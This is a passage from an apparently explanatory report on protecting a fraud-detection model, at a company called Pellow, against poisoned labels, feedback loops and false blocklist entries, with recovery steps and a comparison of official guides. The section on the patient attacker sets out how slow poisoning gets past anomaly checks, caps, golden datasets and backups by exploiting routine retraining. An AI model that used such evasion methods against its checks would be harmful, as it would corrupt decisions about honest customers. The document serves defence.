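Bursztein's main advice about user feedback is not to let a report lead directly to a penalty. The company should check whether the report is genuine and combine it with other signals. Pellow could require two kinds of evidence before it blocks a card, such as a merchant's report and a dispute from the cardholder.

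The two pieces of evidence have to be independent. A merchant's report and a high model score are not independent if the model's features include the shop's fraud rate and the merchant's own reports have raised that rate. In the attack on Tor, a completed connection would have been good additional evidence, because the attacker could forge only the connection request.

Requiring two tests means missing some fraud. If two independent tests each catch 80% of frauds, only 64% will be caught by both. Pellow could still refuse a single payment on the basis of one test and require two for a blocklist entry, which affects every later payment on the card.

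### Expiry dates and appeals

An expiry date limits how long a wrong entry can do harm. Suppose an attacker gets five false entries a day onto Pellow's blocklist. If entries are permanent, there will be 1,825 false ones after a year. If they expire after 30 days, there will never be more than 150. Real criminals' cards and addresses will also drop off the list, so some fraud will get through before Pellow lists them again.

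Pellow should renew an entry only on new evidence, not counting refusals caused by the entry itself. A copied entry should also keep the date of the original evidence. In the earlier example of three blocklists that copied one another, a false report kept an address on the last list until day 67. If all three had counted seven days from the original report, the address would have been off every list after day 7.

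Appeals can correct an entry sooner, but only if a successful appeal changes the list as well as the individual decision. Meta is trying to arrange this for its image banks. Pellow has to check Ines's evidence, because thieves can appeal too. If she proves that she bought the lens, Pellow should remove her email address and both cards from the blocklist, change the label to "legitimate" and find out why the analyst made the mistake.

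### Tracing what an error touched

Bursztein advises companies to prepare for an attack that gets past their defences. They should know whom to call and have a way to delay or stop processing while they investigate. Pellow should first pause retraining and stop automatic additions to the blocklist, because otherwise the error will keep spreading while staff look for it.

An outage can block access to the tools needed to recover from it. During Cloudflare's outages, security systems that depended on the broken network kept some employees from reaching those tools. Cloudflare has since set up backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April 2026.

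Next, Pellow has to find everything the error affected. Suppose the list of anonymising services was wrong for 30 days. Pellow recalculates the scores for that month with a correct list and finds 300 payments that it should have accepted straight away. It had refused 200 of them automatically and sent 100 to analysts, who wrongly confirmed 40 as fraud.

| What remains | Number | Repair |
|---|---|---|
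| Payments refused automatically | 200 | Remove any "fraud" labels and record the outcomes as missing |
| Wrong verdicts | 40 | Reopen the alerts and review them with the correct feature |
| Blocklist entries for those customers' cards and email addresses | 80 | Delete them and recall any copies |
| Later payments refused because of those entries | 150 | Remove them from the training data and from counts of failed payments |
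| An exclusion that analysts added to silence false alarms | 1 | Remove it and check the payments it hid |

The last row concerns missed fraud, since the exclusion may have hidden thieves as well as hotel guests. Pellow therefore has to review both the cases it treated as fraud and some that it treated as harmless.

This work depends on Pellow having recorded, before the error, which version of each feature every decision used, which model produced the score, and whether an analyst relied on it. Sculley and colleagues describe a tool at Google that lets teams label data sources and features and then trace everything that depends on them. They also give the example of a feature that a system logged incorrectly for a few days in September. Unless somebody records those dates, a training run the following year could use the bad values again.

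NIST's taxonomy describes a method called poison forensics that works in the other direction, starting with a wrong decision and looking for the training examples responsible. That would be useful if Pellow noticed that its model was accepting obvious frauds at one shop but didn't know why.

### Why restoring the model isn't enough

Pellow could quickly restore last month's model, but that would not change any of the rows in the table. The blocklist would still block 40 honest customers, and their failed payments would still raise their scores. The false labels would still be in the training data, so the next model would be trained on them.

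Deleting the original false labels isn't enough either, because they may already have produced others. In the earlier example with a loop gain of 0.6, 100 false labels led to 60 more and then another 36. If Pellow then deletes only the original 100, 96 remain, and the latest 36 will eventually lead to about 54 more, so the deletion prevents none of the 150 later errors. With a gain of 1.2, the number of false labels would keep growing.

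The restored model may have problems of its own. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, says recovery can range from restoring data from a backup to retraining a model completely. It points out that earlier models may have the same weakness, and advises companies to test their backups for poisoning. They should also check a system's accuracy and false-positive rate before declaring it back to normal. An old model won't have been trained on recent kinds of fraud, so Pellow might need to review more payments by hand until it has a new one.

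OWASP describes a faster way to repair a model, called selective amnesia. The company first trains the model on clean data with random labels, which erases what it has learned, and then retrains it on the original task with a small set of correct examples. This can take as little as 0.1% of the original training data. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, the method was about 30 times faster than training from scratch. It removes hidden triggers but doesn't correct the blocklist or the stored labels.

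Copied entries are the hardest to repair because they are in other companies' systems. Pellow needs a list of everyone who received each entry, and those recipients have to pass the correction on to anyone who copied the entry from them. Otherwise copies can outlast the original, as they reportedly did after Kaspersky withdrew its verdict on Panda's program. The recovery section of NIST's draft covers models, data, backups and communication with outside parties, but not recalling copied blocklist entries. If shared entries had expiry dates, copies would eventually disappear even if nobody could trace them.

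### How a patient attacker avoids the checks

Most of these checks look for something sudden, large or concentrated in one place. An attacker who accepts slow progress can avoid all three.

| Check | What a patient attacker relies on | What makes it harder for him |
|---|---|---|
| Range and anomaly checks | Each value looks ordinary | Comparing with a fixed past period as well as last week |
| Caps on each source | Many sources each contribute a little | Looking for accounts that act together |
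| Golden dataset | It doesn't include the cases he targets | Adding confirmed cases from the holdout |
| Comparison with the previous model | Each new model differs only slightly | Comparing with a much older model too |
| Action limits | Normal activity is well below the limit | Separate limits for each shop or region |
| Expiry dates | He can supply new evidence | Accepting only independent evidence for renewal |
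| Backups | All the recent ones contain the error | Keeping some much older ones |

The NSA guidance could mislead a company about this kind of attack. It says that slow changes are more likely to be drift, meaning natural changes in the data, while abrupt and dramatic changes are more likely to come from an attacker. That may be true of most incidents, but the guidance also recommends regular retraining on current data to correct drift. A company that mistakes a slow attack for drift and follows this advice will train its model on the poisoned data. The attacker in Kravchik and colleagues' experiment relied on such retraining, moving a sensor reading a little further after each round.

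A slow attacker, though, risks discovery for longer and has to keep replacing his false blocklist entries and training examples as the old ones expire. Slow attacks are still possible, but these defences can make them too much work for a thief who wants a few thousand euros.

### What official guidance recommends

The main guides all recommend basics such as recording where data came from, checking that nobody has altered it, restricting access and being able to restore an earlier version, but they differ in what else they cover.

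| Guide | Most useful to Pellow for | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Practical controls for each stage of training, with their drawbacks | Less detail on correcting later decisions |
| NSA and partner agencies, May 2025 | Protecting stored and purchased data | Its rule for telling drift from attack |
| NIST's taxonomy, March 2025 | Evidence on which technical defences fail | Most defences for hidden triggers were designed for image models |
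| NIST's profile, December 2025 | Recovery | Still a preliminary draft when published |

The guides address feedback loops to some extent. The NSA guidance says that a company should verify and validate its model whenever new data or user feedback enters it, and protect that feedback as carefully as the original training data. For Pellow, that feedback would include every dispute and every analyst's verdict. NIST's taxonomy notes that the real attacks it describes, including those on Gmail's filter, depended on companies continuing to update their models.

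NIST planned to publish a fuller draft of its profile in 2026, so more detailed advice may follow. In January, NIST (2026) also released an outline of security controls for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, such as fraud detectors. That project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS)*, because an executive order in September required US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".
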